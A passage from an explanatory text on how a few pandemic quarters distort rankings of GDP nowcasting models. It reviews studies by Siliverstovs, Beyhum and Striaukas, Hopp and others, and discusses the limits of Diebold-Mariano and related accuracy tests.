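| Errors in the two pandemic quarters (points) | 9 and 6 | 5 and 4 |
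| Total squared error in those quarters | 117 | 41 |
| Total squared error in all 40 quarters | 123.08 | 50.50 |
| RMSE over all 40 quarters | 1.75 | 1.12 |

Model A's RMSE is 20% lower than Model B's in the calm quarters, but Model B's is 36% lower over the whole sample. The two pandemic quarters account for 95% of Model A's total squared error and 81% of Model B's.

In an average calm quarter, A's squared error is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 lower than B's. In the pandemic, it was 117 − 41 = 76 higher. A would therefore need 76 / 0.09, or about 844 calm quarters (211 years), to regain the lead.

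The mean absolute error (MAE) gives large errors less weight than the RMSE does. If the calm errors follow a normal distribution, their MAE is about 0.8 times their RMSE, so it is 0.32 for A and 0.40 for B. Over all 40 quarters, the MAE is (38 × 0.32 + 15) / 40 = 0.68 for A and (38 × 0.40 + 9) / 40 = 0.61 for B. B still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 36% to 11%, and A would need only 75 calm quarters to overtake it. The median absolute error would put A first, because two quarters out of 40 hardly affect a median, but it would also hide A's 9-point miss.

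### Two ways to measure a quarter's influence

The running total C, used earlier for the 2008 recession, shows whether a model won through many small gains or one large one, which a single average cannot show. Welch and Goyal introduced it in 2008, and economists call it the cumulated sum of squared forecast error differences. It rises when the model has the smaller squared error and falls when the benchmark does. With A as the model and B as the benchmark, C rises by an average of 0.09 per calm quarter and reaches 3.42 after 38 of them. It then falls to −52.58 in the first pandemic quarter and −72.58 in the second. On a chart, these drops are so large that C looks almost flat over the calm quarters.

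C identifies the influential quarters, but it is in squared points, so it does not show how far each one moves the relative MSE that studies usually publish. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, proposed a second measure for this, the recursive relative MSE with rearranged observations:

1. For each quarter, calculate the gap between the two squared errors, ignoring its sign.
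2. Sort the quarters from the smallest gap to the largest.
3. Add the quarters one at a time in this order, and after each one calculate Σm² / Σb² − 1, where m is the model's error and b is the benchmark's.

A value of −0.36 means that the model's MSE is 36% below the benchmark's. In the example, the last steps are:

| Quarters included | Σm² (A) | Σb² (B) | Relative MSE of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 calm quarters | 6.08 | 9.50 | −36% |
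| Second pandemic quarter added | 42.08 | 25.50 | +65% |
| First pandemic quarter added | 123.08 | 50.50 | +144% |

Sorting matters because a ratio calculated in chronological order barely moves after a huge error, whatever happens next. It can also move in a misleading direction. In chronological order, A's relative MSE is +152% after the first pandemic quarter and +144% after the second, so A seems to recover even though it did worse than B again. The relative MSE falls when the ratio for the new quarter is below the running ratio, and A's squared error in that quarter was 2.25 times B's, compared with a running ratio of 2.52.

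Sorting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In applications, Siliverstovs sorts the quarters within each phase of the business cycle, starting with expansions and then adding one recession after another. The final value is the same in any order, but the size of each step depends on which quarters came before it.

### The New York Fed's nowcast from 2002 to 2020

In his study of the New York Fed's factor model, Siliverstovs applied both measures to 74 quarters, from 2002Q1 to 2020Q2. Of these, 65 were in expansions, seven in the recession of 2007–09 and two in the pandemic. The table gives the percentage difference between the model's MSE and that of the historical mean at three of the 21 weekly dates. A negative number means the factor model had the lower MSE.

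| Weeks before the advance GDP estimate | Expansions | 2007–09 recession | All quarters to 2019Q4 | Both recessions | All quarters to 2020Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +71.8 | −22.7 | +16.5 | −13.0 | −5.4 |
| 10 | +28.0 | −72.9 | −30.8 | −92.7 | −81.8 |
| 0 | −2.2 | −92.2 | −54.6 | −75.2 | −68.6 |

Siliverstovs puts the model's reduction in MSE during recessions at about 90%. This holds for the last nowcasts in 2007–09 and, with 2020 included, for nowcasts made seven to 12 weeks before the release. For the last nowcasts with 2020 included, the reduction is 75%, because by then the model's nowcast for 2020Q2 had become far too high.

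In expansions, the model had no real advantage over the historical mean at any date. It was much less accurate early on and caught up only in the last four weeks. Even in the week of the release, its MSE was 9% below the mean's when measured against advance GDP estimates but 7% above it when measured against the latest ones.

Adding the two pandemic quarters of 2020 did not change the ranking 10 weeks before the release or in the week of the release, where the factor model already ranked first because of the 2007–09 recession. It did reverse the ranking 18 to 20 weeks before the release. At that range, the historical mean was more accurate over the 72 quarters to 2019Q4, even with the recession included, but the factor model was more accurate once the pandemic quarters were added. Siliverstovs attributes the reversal at 20 weeks to 2020Q2 alone.

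However, the factor model did not foresee the collapse. Its nowcast 20 weeks before the release dates from early March 2020 and gave no sign of a severe recession. The published averages imply that it missed the official figure by roughly 33 points, while the historical mean missed by 34 or 35. The small difference counts for so much because

b² − m² = (b − m)(b + m)

When two models miss by 35 and 33 points, their squared errors differ by 136, but the same two-point difference produces a gap of only 4 when they miss by 2 and 0. Any model that forecast slightly lower growth than the average model in March 2020 would have gained the same advantage, whether or not its lower forecast had anything to do with the virus.

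The factor model's gain is also lasting. At 20 weeks, the averages imply that C rose from about −57 at the end of 2019 to about +86 in mid-2020. C falls by about 1.6 per quarter in expansions, so the historical mean would regain first place only after another 54 quarters of expansion, or more than 13 years.

### Euro area GDP from 2006 to 2020

Siliverstovs's euro area test used a small dynamic factor model with five monthly indicators: industrial production, industrial orders, exports within and outside the euro area, and a sentiment index. It was a pseudo-real-time test, with each nowcast made just after the quarter ended. Of the 59 quarters from 2006Q1 to 2020Q3, 14 fell in three recessions, the last of them 2020Q1 to 2020Q3. These are the MSEs, based on quarterly growth in percent:

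| Model | Expansions | All quarters to 2019Q4 | All quarters to 2020Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.066 | 0.474 | 5.859 |
| Factor model | 0.088 | 0.184 | 2.209 |
| AR(2) | 0.080 | 0.449 | 17.944 |

The factor model ranked first with or without 2020. Its MSE was 61% lower than the historical mean's without 2020 and 62% lower with it, even though including 2020 raised the factor model's MSE twelvefold. The percentage barely changed because the factor model's total squared error in the three pandemic quarters was also about 62% lower than the mean's. In expansions, which account for 45 of the 59 quarters, the factor model was the least accurate of the three models.

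The rearranged measure shows large movements that are not visible in the stable ratio. In 2020Q1, the factor model's squared error was 14.7, compared with 16.9 for the historical mean. This advantage was so small that the factor model's lead over the whole sample fell from 61% to about 42%. The other two pandemic quarters restored the lead.

The AR(2) has a slightly lower MSE than the historical mean when the pandemic quarters are excluded, but three times its MSE when they are included. Nearly all of the increase comes from 2020Q3. When the second quarter's collapse entered the estimation sample, the AR(2)'s coefficients changed so much that they implied explosive growth or decline. The model predicted that GDP would fall by another 17.8% in the third quarter, while the historical mean predicted growth of 0.2%. GDP rose by 12.7%. The AR(2)'s error of 30.5 points in that quarter accounts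 for about 88% of its total squared error over 59 quarters.

If the test had ended one quarter earlier, the AR(2)'s MSE would have been about a third lower than the historical mean's because, unlike the mean, it forecast a bad second quarter after a bad first one. The New York study does end in 2020Q2, and its autoregression still beats the historical mean over the full sample. Much of the studies' apparent disagreement about which benchmark is better comes from their samples ending one quarter apart.

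The AR(2)'s failure also depends on the decision to re-estimate it on the extreme data. The factor model coped better with the same treatment. Siliverstovs compared its pandemic nowcasts with those from coefficients frozen at their 2019Q4 values:

| Quarter | Official growth (%) | Re-estimated (%) | Frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020Q1 | −3.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2020Q2 | −11.8 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| 2020Q3 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

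Re-estimation made the model respond more strongly to its indicators and made shocks fade faster in it. The estimated persistence of the factor fell from about 0.8 to 0.16 for the second-quarter nowcast and 0.28 for the third-quarter one. Both changes suited a quarter of collapse followed by a quarter of rebound. By contrast, Schorfheide and Song's VAR forecasts for the following quarters became worse when they added the extreme months. But the result for re-estimation rests on two quarters, and the nowcast was still at least 7 points off in both.

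Pooling recessions and expansions hides how much forecast errors differ between them. *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* (Siliverstovs, 2021) reports that the historical mean's MSE is 33 times as large in recessions as in expansions before 2020, and 371 times as large with the pandemic included. For the factor model, the ratio rises from 7 to 103. Siliverstovs concludes that without recessions, nobody would consider using this factor model.

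### Factors added to a sparse regression

*Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* (Beyhum and Striaukas, 2024) reports the clearest reversal in ranking between two elaborate models. The first is the sparse-group lasso with MIDAS, which keeps a few indicators and drops the rest. The second adds common factors extracted from all the monthly series. The lasso penalty does not apply to these factors, so they always stay in the regression. This combination is meant to capture both shocks that hit a few series and shocks that hit nearly all of them at once.

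They nowcast the advance estimate of US GDP growth with 76 monthly economic series and 36 weekly financial ones. The monthly data and the GDP figures were real-time vintages, and the estimation window expanded from 1984Q1. These are the RMSEs relative to an AR(4) in two evaluation samples:

| Model | Two months before quarter's end | One month before | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2008Q1 to 2019Q4** | | | |
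| Factors only | 0.962 | 0.911 | 0.851 |
| Sparse only | 0.827 | 0.837 | 0.733 |
| Sparse with factors | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| **2008Q1 to 2022Q2** | | | |
| Factors only | 0.590 | 0.495 | 0.580 |
| Sparse only | 0.572 | 0.435 | 0.559 |
| Sparse with factors | 0.580 | 0.340 | 0.251 |

At the end of the quarter, the sparse model was slightly more accurate than the combined model before the pandemic, but when the sample ran to 2022, the combined model's RMSE was less than half the sparse model's. Two months before the end of the quarter, the sparse model led narrowly in both samples, and one month before, the combined model led in both. The factors-only model ranked last in every column.

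The reversal is as lopsided as in the invented example. The ratios imply that the sparse model's squared error was about 0.13 lower per quarter than the combined model's up to 2019Q4, then over 1,300 higher in total across the next ten quarters. The sparse model would need about 10,000 more quarters like those before 2020 to regain the lead. But its earlier lead was so small that it could easily be due to chance, and it was not uniform. Beyhum and Striaukas found that the combined model did better in the financial crisis and the sparse model in the stable years afterwards.

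The charts for 2020Q2 and 2020Q3 suggest why the pandemic affected the rankings so much. The sparse model underestimated both the fall and the rebound, the factor-only model was erratic, and the combined model came close to the official figures in both quarters. Beyhum and Striaukas added the factors to handle a collapse in nearly every series at once. However, they developed the method after seeing the pandemic, so 2020 is not an independent test of it.

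The table also shows that a relative RMSE can mislead when the benchmark forecasts poorly. The sparse model's end-of-quarter ratio improved from 0.733 to 0.559 when the pandemic entered the sample, but its actual RMSE rose from 1.4 to 5.3 points of annualised growth. The ratio fell because the AR(4)'s RMSE rose proportionally more, from 1.9 to 9.6 points.

Beyhum and Striaukas also replaced their estimated factors with published indexes of economic activity. At the end of the quarter, the pre-pandemic order from lowest ratio to highest was the Chicago Fed's monthly index (0.732), the weekly Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index (0.742) and the estimated factors (0.756). In the longer sample the order is reversed, with ratios of 0.334, 0.258 and 0.251. But two months before the end of the quarter, the Chicago index has by far the lowest ratio in the longer sample, at 0.325 compared with 0.580 for the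 estimated factors. All these results depend on a few quarters, so small differences in how each version responded to one month of data can move it from last to first.

### Comparisons without a clear reversal

In some comparisons, there was no earlier ranking for the pandemic quarters to reverse. Hecq, Ternes and Wilms (2022), in *Hierarchical Regularizers for Mixed-Frequency Vector Autoregressions*, nowcast US GDP from 2019Q1 to 2021Q2. They used a mixed-frequency VAR with a penalty that drops older data before newer data, selected the indicators whose surprises moved with those in GDP, and combined them into one index. They compared the index with a Bayesian mixed-frequency VAR and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

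The three nowcasts were practically the same and close to actual growth in all four quarters of 2019, but diverged in 2020. The professional forecasters missed the small first-quarter fall because their survey was taken mid-quarter, before most of the closures. For the second quarter, they predicted a much deeper fall than either model did. The Bayesian VAR tracked the third-quarter rebound best and agreed with the index again by the fourth quarter. Hecq and colleagues show this comparison in a chart without error figures, so it gives no overall ranking, and the four quarters of 2019 are too few to establish that the methods are equally good in calm times.

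They do give errors for three sizes of their own model, with 22, 55 and 91 series. With data for the first two months of each quarter, the medium model had the lowest MSE, about half that of the small one. With all three months, the small model was best, and the medium model's MSE was 2.6 times its two-month value. New data should not normally make a nowcast so much worse, but in a ten-quarter sample that includes 2020, one or two bad nowcasts are enough to raise the MSE that much. The choice of indicators also broke down at the start of the pandemic, when the small model dropped almost everything except output and income data for the first month of the quarter.

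Hopp compared 12 methods over three turbulent periods instead of splitting one sample at 2020. A later version of the benchmark has 17 methods and a continuous test from 2002 to 2022, with the same two methods in front. In the 12-method version, these are the RMSEs for US GDP relative to an autoregressive moving-average model, averaged over five dates, for eight of the methods:

| Method | 1972Q1–1983Q4 | 2005Q1–2010Q4 | 2016Q1–2021Q3 |
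|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Bayesian mixed-frequency VAR | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| OLS regression | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Simple neural network | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| MIDAS | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Boosted trees | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The LSTM and the Bayesian VAR took the first two places in both the financial crisis and the pandemic period, and the tree-based methods were near the bottom in all three periods. The places in between changed a lot. OLS rose from eighth in 2005–10 to third in the last period, and the simple neural network rose from eleventh in the earliest period to fourth in the last.

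Even the order of the top two models depends on the date of the nowcast. For a second-quarter nowcast, the five dates run from April to August. In the period that includes the pandemic, the LSTM's relative RMSE in May was 0.19 and the Bayesian VAR's was 0.61. In June, the LSTM's was 0.22 and the Bayesian VAR's was 0.15, and the Bayesian VAR stayed ahead in July and August. The LSTM's better average comes entirely from the first two dates. The choice of error measure changes the ranking only below the top two. MIDAS was sixth by RMSE and third by MAE, while the factor model was fifth by RMSE and seventh by MAE.

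Hopp's last period combines 16 quarters before 2020 with seven from 2020 and 2021, so the table can't show whether the ranking was different before the pandemic. Most of the methods also kept coefficients estimated on data up to 2015, so the extreme months could not distort them, while the benchmark and the two VARs updated theirs as new data arrived. Updating may have made the benchmark less accurate in 2020 and the other methods look better by comparison, although the Bayesian VAR did well despite it.

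Huber and colleagues' regression trees, by contrast, had a lower RMSE than a linear VAR until the first two quarters of 2020 were included, when the VAR's nowcasts became the more accurate. The trees still led on the log score, which also evaluates the forecast ranges.

### An impossible pair of errors for India

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn added case studies of China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam to their simulations. Using revised data, they scored nowcasts made at the end of each quarter from 2018Q1 to 2024Q1, then scored 2020Q1 to 2022Q4 separately. They conclude that bridge equations and dynamic factor models do best in four of the six countries. For the pandemic years, they report that no model beat the benchmark in India, Mauritius or Vietnam.

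The two sets of errors can't both be right. For India's bridge model, the RMSE is 0.03 over the whole test and 0.10 over 2020 to 2022, in units where 0.01 is about one percentage point of growth. The whole test has 25 quarters, and 12 of them are in the shorter period. Squared errors can't be negative, so the total over 25 quarters must be at least as large as the total over 12:

25 × (RMSE over all quarters)² ≥ 12 × (RMSE for 2020–2022)²

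RMSE over all quarters ≥ 0.10 × √(12/25) = 0.069

Even if the bridge model had made no error in the other 13 quarters, its RMSE over the whole test would have been about 0.07. Rounding can't explain the difference from the printed 0.03, which can stand for at most 0.035. If the 0.10 was really 0.095, the whole-test RMSE would still be at least 0.066.

At least 11 of the 42 pairs of errors for the traditional models fail the same check as India's bridge model, after allowing for rounding. The bridge equation fails it in four countries and the dynamic factor model in three. All the pairs for the machine-learning methods pass. The benchmark's errors also pass, but some are hard to believe. In Mauritius, its RMSE is 0.01 for 2020–2022 and 0.08 for the whole test period, so a model that used only past GDP would have been about ten times as accurate in the pandemic as outside it.

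The two sets of figures most likely come from different runs or versions of the models, but readers can't tell from the paper which set is correct, and the ranking depends on it. The elastic net's RMSE for India is 0.04 over the whole test period and 0.06 for 2020–2022. If the bridge model's whole-period RMSE of 0.03 is right, its RMSE for 2020–2022 was at most about 0.04, and it was more accurate than the elastic net in both periods. If its 2020–2022 RMSE of 0.10 is right, its whole-period RMSE was at least 0.07, and it was less accurate in both.

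The case studies are therefore weak evidence that traditional models beat machine learning, and they can't show whether the pandemic changed that order. They are more useful for comparing machine-learning methods with each other. The lasso and the elastic net ranked at or near the top in both periods, though a linear support vector regression was slightly ahead in India and Mauritius during the pandemic years. Nonlinear methods such as random forests did not overtake them in 2020–2022. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn also cite a 2022 IMF study of European economies by Dauphin and colleagues as evidence that the best model varies with the country, the data and the period.

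### Whether to leave these quarters out of the score

A forecaster can reasonably leave the extreme months out of the estimation sample but keep them in the evaluation sample, or do the reverse. Dropping them from estimation keeps them from distorting the model's coefficients, while dropping them from evaluation changes what a model must do well to score highly.

One reason to exclude the pandemic quarters is that the shock is unlikely to recur in the same form. Governments closed large parts of the economy within days and reopened them within months, so nowcast errors depended heavily on the timing of those decisions relative to the calendar and the data releases. GDPNow and the New York Fed's model swapped ranks twice between 1 May and July 2020 while nowcasting the same quarter, so a ranking based on that quarter mostly reflects the date on which the researcher took the nowcasts. The collapse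 and the rebound were also parts of the same event, which makes the two quarters closer to one independent observation than two.

Large errors matter most to users. A central bank loses little if its nowcast is 0.1 point worse in a normal quarter, but possibly a lot if it misjudges a slump. A researcher who drops every quarter in which the models failed will also overstate their accuracy, and the same argument could have removed 2008Q4. Some of the failures of 2020 also came from real defects in the models. An autoregression that predicts a second collapse of 17.8% after one bad quarter has unstable coefficients, and a forecaster would want to know that before the next crisis. Siliverstovs argues that researchers can't ignore such errors and should report results for expansions and recessions separately.

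The argument about harm does not fully justify squared errors. Squaring counts an increase in error from 33 to 35 points as 34 times as harmful as an increase from 0 to 2. But a nowcast that is 33 points off has already failed, and two more points would hardly change any decision. If all errors above some limit do the same harm, model A in the invented example ranks first when the limit is below about 4.4 points, and B ranks first when it is higher. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse an error of 9 points is for the user than an error of 5, which no forecasting test can determine.

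It also depends on how often such quarters will occur. The 40-quarter sample implicitly assumes that one quarter in 20 is like 2020, which is surely too many. But excluding the pandemic assumes that there will never be another. If p is the share of such quarters, A and B have the same expected MSE when

0.09(1 − p) = 38p

where 38 is half of the 76 that A lost over the two pandemic quarters. The solution is p = 0.0024, or one quarter in about 420. A forecaster who minimises squared error and expects two such quarters a century should still choose B, although A is better in more than 99% of quarters. This assumes that B would again make the smaller errors in the next crisis, and the only evidence for that is two quarters of the last one.

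## Statistical tests of whether one nowcast is better than another

A model with a lower RMSE than another may be more accurate, or it may have scored better by chance in the quarters tested. Economists use significance tests to distinguish these cases. The tests work fairly well when two models differ a little in many quarters, but badly when nearly all of the difference comes from a few quarters, as it did in 2020. A change in ranking that depends on three quarters or fewer can't be statistically significant under the basic version of the standard test, however large the errors were.

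### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It starts from the difference between the squared errors of two models, A and B, in each quarter:

dₜ = (error of A in quarter t)² − (error of B in quarter t)²

A positive value means that B was more accurate. If d̄ is the average of these differences over T quarters and s is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

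t = d̄ / (s / √T)

If the models are equally accurate, t roughly follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The same test works with absolute errors. If neighbouring differences are correlated, as they usually are in forecasts made several quarters ahead, the forecaster adds their covariances to s².

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, explains that the test assumes only that dₜ has the same mean, variance and autocovariances throughout the sample. Breaks in dₜ need not violate this assumption if they recur in a stable pattern, as recessions might. But a sample with one pandemic provides almost no evidence of how often pandemics recur. Diebold also warns that the test compares forecasts, not models. A good model can produce worse forecasts because its coefficients were badly estimated.

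In small samples, the original test can find significant differences too often. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, simulated equally accurate forecasts over 40 quarters. The test should have found a significant difference 5% of the time, but found one 7.7% of the time when errors were correlated over one quarter and 19.6% when they were correlated over five. Their corrected versions stay close to 5%. In one of them, the critical value for 40 quarters rises from 1.96 to about 2.4, which makes real differences harder to detect. The simulated errors are normally distributed, so these results do not cover a quarter like 2020Q2.

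### Why one quarter always gives a t-statistic of 1

Suppose two models make identical errors in every quarter except one, in which their squared errors differ by D. Then

d̄ = D / T

s² = [D² − T(D/T)²] / (T − 1) = D² / T

t = (D/T) / (D/T) = 1

The second D/T is the standard error, s/√T. A larger D raises the average and the standard error in the same proportion, so t is 1 whether D is 0.1 or 1,000 (or −1 if A was the better model). *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) proves that t still tends to 1 or −1 with ordinary differences in the other quarters and with autocorrelation, provided the extreme difference grows faster than the square root of the sample size.

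In the earlier invented example, model A's squared error was higher than model B's by 56 and 20 in the two pandemic quarters and lower by 0.09 in an average calm quarter. If the difference (A minus B) is exactly −0.09 in all 38 calm quarters, its average over all 40 quarters is 1.81, with a standard deviation of 9.34 and a standard error of 1.48, so t is 1.23. B's RMSE is 36% lower than A's, but the difference in accuracy is not statistically significant.

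A similar limit applies to any ranking that depends on a few quarters. Let S be the sum of all the differences, and suppose that B leads, so S is positive. If A would lead or tie without some group of k quarters, the differences in those k quarters must add up to at least S, and their squares to at least S²/k. Putting this into the formula for t gives

t ≤ √[k(T − 1) / (T − k)]

| Quarters that decide the ranking | Highest possible t with 40 quarters |
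|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.08 |

In the test by Siliverstovs, the New York Fed's model was more accurate than the historical mean at the 20-week horizon only because of 2020Q2. The t-statistic for that difference is therefore at most 1 before any correction for autocorrelation, whatever the individual errors were.

A longer recession can produce a significant result, but Siliverstovs and Wochner found that for at least two thirds of their 216 series, the score for the whole sample overstated how well the factor model did in expansions.

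### What the test misses when it includes the pandemic

In such a sample, the test would probably miss a real difference between the models, so a low t-statistic is not evidence that they are equally good. Adding pandemic quarters can even hide a difference that was significant without them. Suppose the 38 calm differences in the example have a mean of −0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.25. On their own they give a t-statistic of −2.2, so A is significantly better. Adding the two pandemic quarters raises the standard error from 0.04 to 1.48, and the difference is no longer significant.

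Iacone and colleagues compared nowcasts of US nominal GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive benchmark. The Diebold-Mariano test favoured the survey when they excluded the pandemic, but not when they included it. They recommend leaving short periods like this out of the comparison.

For an event whose date is known, they suggest a separate test, the S test, adapted from Andrews (2003). It takes the squared deviation of dₜ from its average and compares the value in the event quarter with the values in the other quarters. If the event quarter's value is larger than 95% of the others, the difference between the models was unusual in that quarter. When the date is unknown, they use a related procedure to find the most extreme value.

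The S test would easily detect the difference of 56 in the example. But it assumes that the differences in calm periods all come from the same distribution, which rules out changes in volatility. It also can show only that B's advantage in 2020Q2 was unusual, not that B would have an advantage in the next crisis, which is usually what forecasters want to know.

### Accuracy that depends on conditions or drifts over time

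The Diebold-Mariano test asks which forecast was better on average. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, developed a test of whether a forecaster could have predicted which one would be better. The working-paper version, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003), describes the procedure for forecasts one period ahead:

1. Choose one or more variables known when the nowcast is made, such as a constant, the latest value of dₜ or a business survey.
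2. Multiply each of them by the next difference, dₜ₊₁.
3. Regress the number 1 on these products, without an intercept, and multiply the number of quarters by the regression's R².
4. Compare the result with the critical value, which is 3.84 for one variable and 5.99 for two.

If the test rejects, the forecaster can regress dₜ₊₁ on the same variables and use the model with the lower predicted error next time.

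The test treats the length of the estimation window as part of the forecasting method, and it requires a window of limited length. Most of the GDP tests described so far use expanding windows, so it doesn't apply to them. The test also needs a lot of data. In simulations with 368 months, it detected a fairly weak pattern in the differences, with a correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 from one month to the next, only a little more than half the time. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that with rolling windows, the hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy can't be true, so rejecting it may mean little.

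The test also doesn't solve the problem of 2020. The products in the second step are zero whenever the models have equal errors, so the regression can fit the number 1 only in quarters when their errors differ. The statistic therefore can't exceed the number of those quarters. If two models' errors differ only in 2020Q2 and 2020Q3, the statistic is at most 2, well below 3.84.

The relative accuracy of two nowcasts can also change over time. *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) introduces the fluctuation test, which calculates a t-statistic for every run of, say, 20 consecutive quarters and compares the largest with a critical value that accounts for the number of runs tested. A companion test checks for a single lasting reversal in relative accuracy. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015)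 instead applies standard tests for structural breaks to the average of dₜ.

In an example from *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021), a model based on interest rates predicted the pound-dollar exchange rate about as well as a random walk over the whole sample, and the standard tests found no significant difference. But the fluctuation test showed that the interest rate model was better in the mid-1980s, though not afterwards.

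The fluctuation test works best on changes that last for a substantial part of the sample. When it compares runs of quarters as short as a tenth of the sample, it finds too many false differences. In a sample of 40 quarters, such a run is four quarters, which is longer than the worst of the pandemic lasted. The test also divides by a standard deviation calculated from the whole sample, which one extreme quarter can inflate.

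### One pandemic as one episode

The collapse and rebound of 2020 were parts of one event, so the differences dₜ in those two quarters are probably correlated. In the invented example, adding the covariance between neighbouring quarters to the variance lowers t from 1.23 to about 1.0, almost exactly the value for a single quarter.

More countries add less evidence than their number suggests. If the differences dₜ for n countries are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

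n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations. With a correlation of 0.8, 20 countries are worth 1.23 observations and 100 countries are worth 1.25. The number can never exceed 1/ρ. The same formula applies to nowcasts made in different months, which share the same GDP outcome. The regression-tree study by Huber and colleagues covered four countries and three monthly nowcasts per quarter, but all its pandemic evidence came from the same two quarters.

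Data from many countries can show whether a result depends on one country's release calendar or choice of indicators, but not whether it would hold in a banking crisis or a war.

If two models are equally good and crises are independent, the probability that one of them is more accurate in all k crises is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. This is 12.5% for four crises and 3.1% for six, the smallest number that gives a probability below 5%. The United States has had four recessions since 1985, so even a model that was more accurate than the other in all of them would not be significantly better at the 5% level.

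### The model confidence set and the StarTime study

With many models, testing every pair makes some false findings likely. Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set, published in 2011, compares the models together:

1. Test whether all the models are equally accurate.
2. If the test rejects this, drop the model that does worst relative to the uncertainty about its score.
3. Repeat until the test no longer rejects.

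At the 95% level, the remaining set should contain the best model about 95% of the time. The critical values usually come from the bootstrap, which draws thousands of artificial samples from the observed errors. The method needs reasonably stable differences between models and enough quarters to resample. With 26 quarters and simple resampling, each quarter is missing from 36% of the artificial samples, so results vary greatly across samples when one quarter dominates.

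In *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026) used the method to test StarTime, their new model for mixed-frequency data. StarTime arranges each indicator's past values in a hierarchy of days, weeks, months and quarters. A penalty can give neighbouring values the same coefficient or drop them from the model. A second version, Post StarTime, re-estimates the coefficients after this selection to reduce the bias from the penalty.

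They nowcast US GDP growth with revised data and rolling windows. With a window of 105 quarters, the test covers 26 quarters, from 2019Q1 to 2025Q2. They date the COVID period from 2020Q1 to 2021Q4, the quarters in which the largest squared error of any model was more than five times the sample median. These RMSEs, in points of quarterly growth, come from their published MSEs for the models with 49 predictors:

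| Model | 18 other quarters | 8 COVID quarters | All 26 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post StarTime | 0.41 | 2.46 | 1.41 |
| StarTime | 0.39 | 2.73 | 1.55 |
| Sparse-group lasso with MIDAS | 0.39 | 3.39 | 1.91 |
| AR(1) | 0.54 | 6.54 | 3.66 |
| Random walk | 0.59 | 7.07 | 3.95 |

The model confidence set excludes no model, either over all 26 quarters or outside the COVID period. Even the AR(1) stays in, although its MSE in the COVID quarters was seven times as large as Post StarTime's. Its p-value is 0.53 over all quarters and 0.999 outside the COVID period, and a model is dropped only when its p-value is below 0.05. Post StarTime ranks first over all quarters but third outside the COVID period. Corillon and colleagues conclude that no single model dominates.

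The errors outside the COVID period are small partly because the rule used to date the period removes quarters in which the models did badly. The threshold is also low. If one model's errors were normally distributed, about 13% of ordinary quarters would have squared errors above five times the median, so a forecaster using the rule still has to judge which of the flagged quarters belong to a crisis. With 18 quarters left, a test is unlikely to distinguish RMSEs of 0.39 and 0.41. The data therefore can't identify the best model, though the models may still differ in accuracy.

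### Choosing an estimation window after a break

If tests can't identify the best model, a forecaster can try to make the choice matter less, for example by adjusting the estimation window after a structural break. Using only post-break data avoids bias but leaves few quarters for estimation. Pesaran and Timmermann showed in 2007 that including some pre-break data can lower the expected squared error.

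Suppose average growth changed by 0.3 point eight quarters ago, and quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 0.6 point. A forecaster estimates the new average from those eight quarters and some earlier ones:

| Quarters kept from before the break | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0450 | 0.0450 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0327 | 0.0394 |
| 8 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0450 |
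| 40 | 0.0625 | 0.0075 | 0.0700 |

Keeping three old quarters is best, but it lowers the RMSE of the forecast only from 0.636 to 0.632, because growth itself also varies from quarter to quarter. Finding the best window also requires knowing the date and size of the break. With eight quarters, the standard error of the new average is 0.21 point, so the forecaster could hardly tell a change of 0.3 from no change. Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed choosing the window by its recent forecast errors or averaging forecasts from several windows. Averaging requires less knowledge of the break, but it always includes some windows that are too long or too short.

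In the StarTime study, the better window length for the sparse-group lasso in the eight COVID quarters depended on the number of predictors. With 49 predictors, lengthening the window from 66 to 105 quarters lowered the RMSE from 4.5 to 3.4 points. With 398 predictors, the longer window raised it from 4.1 to 4.9. Rossi adds that a break in a model's coefficients need not change its forecasting performance, and that performance can change without such a break. She therefore advises forecasters to monitor the forecasts themselves.

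### Combining forecasts with equal weights

Averaging several forecasts avoids having to choose one. In theory, more accurate forecasts should get more weight. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ, the best weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

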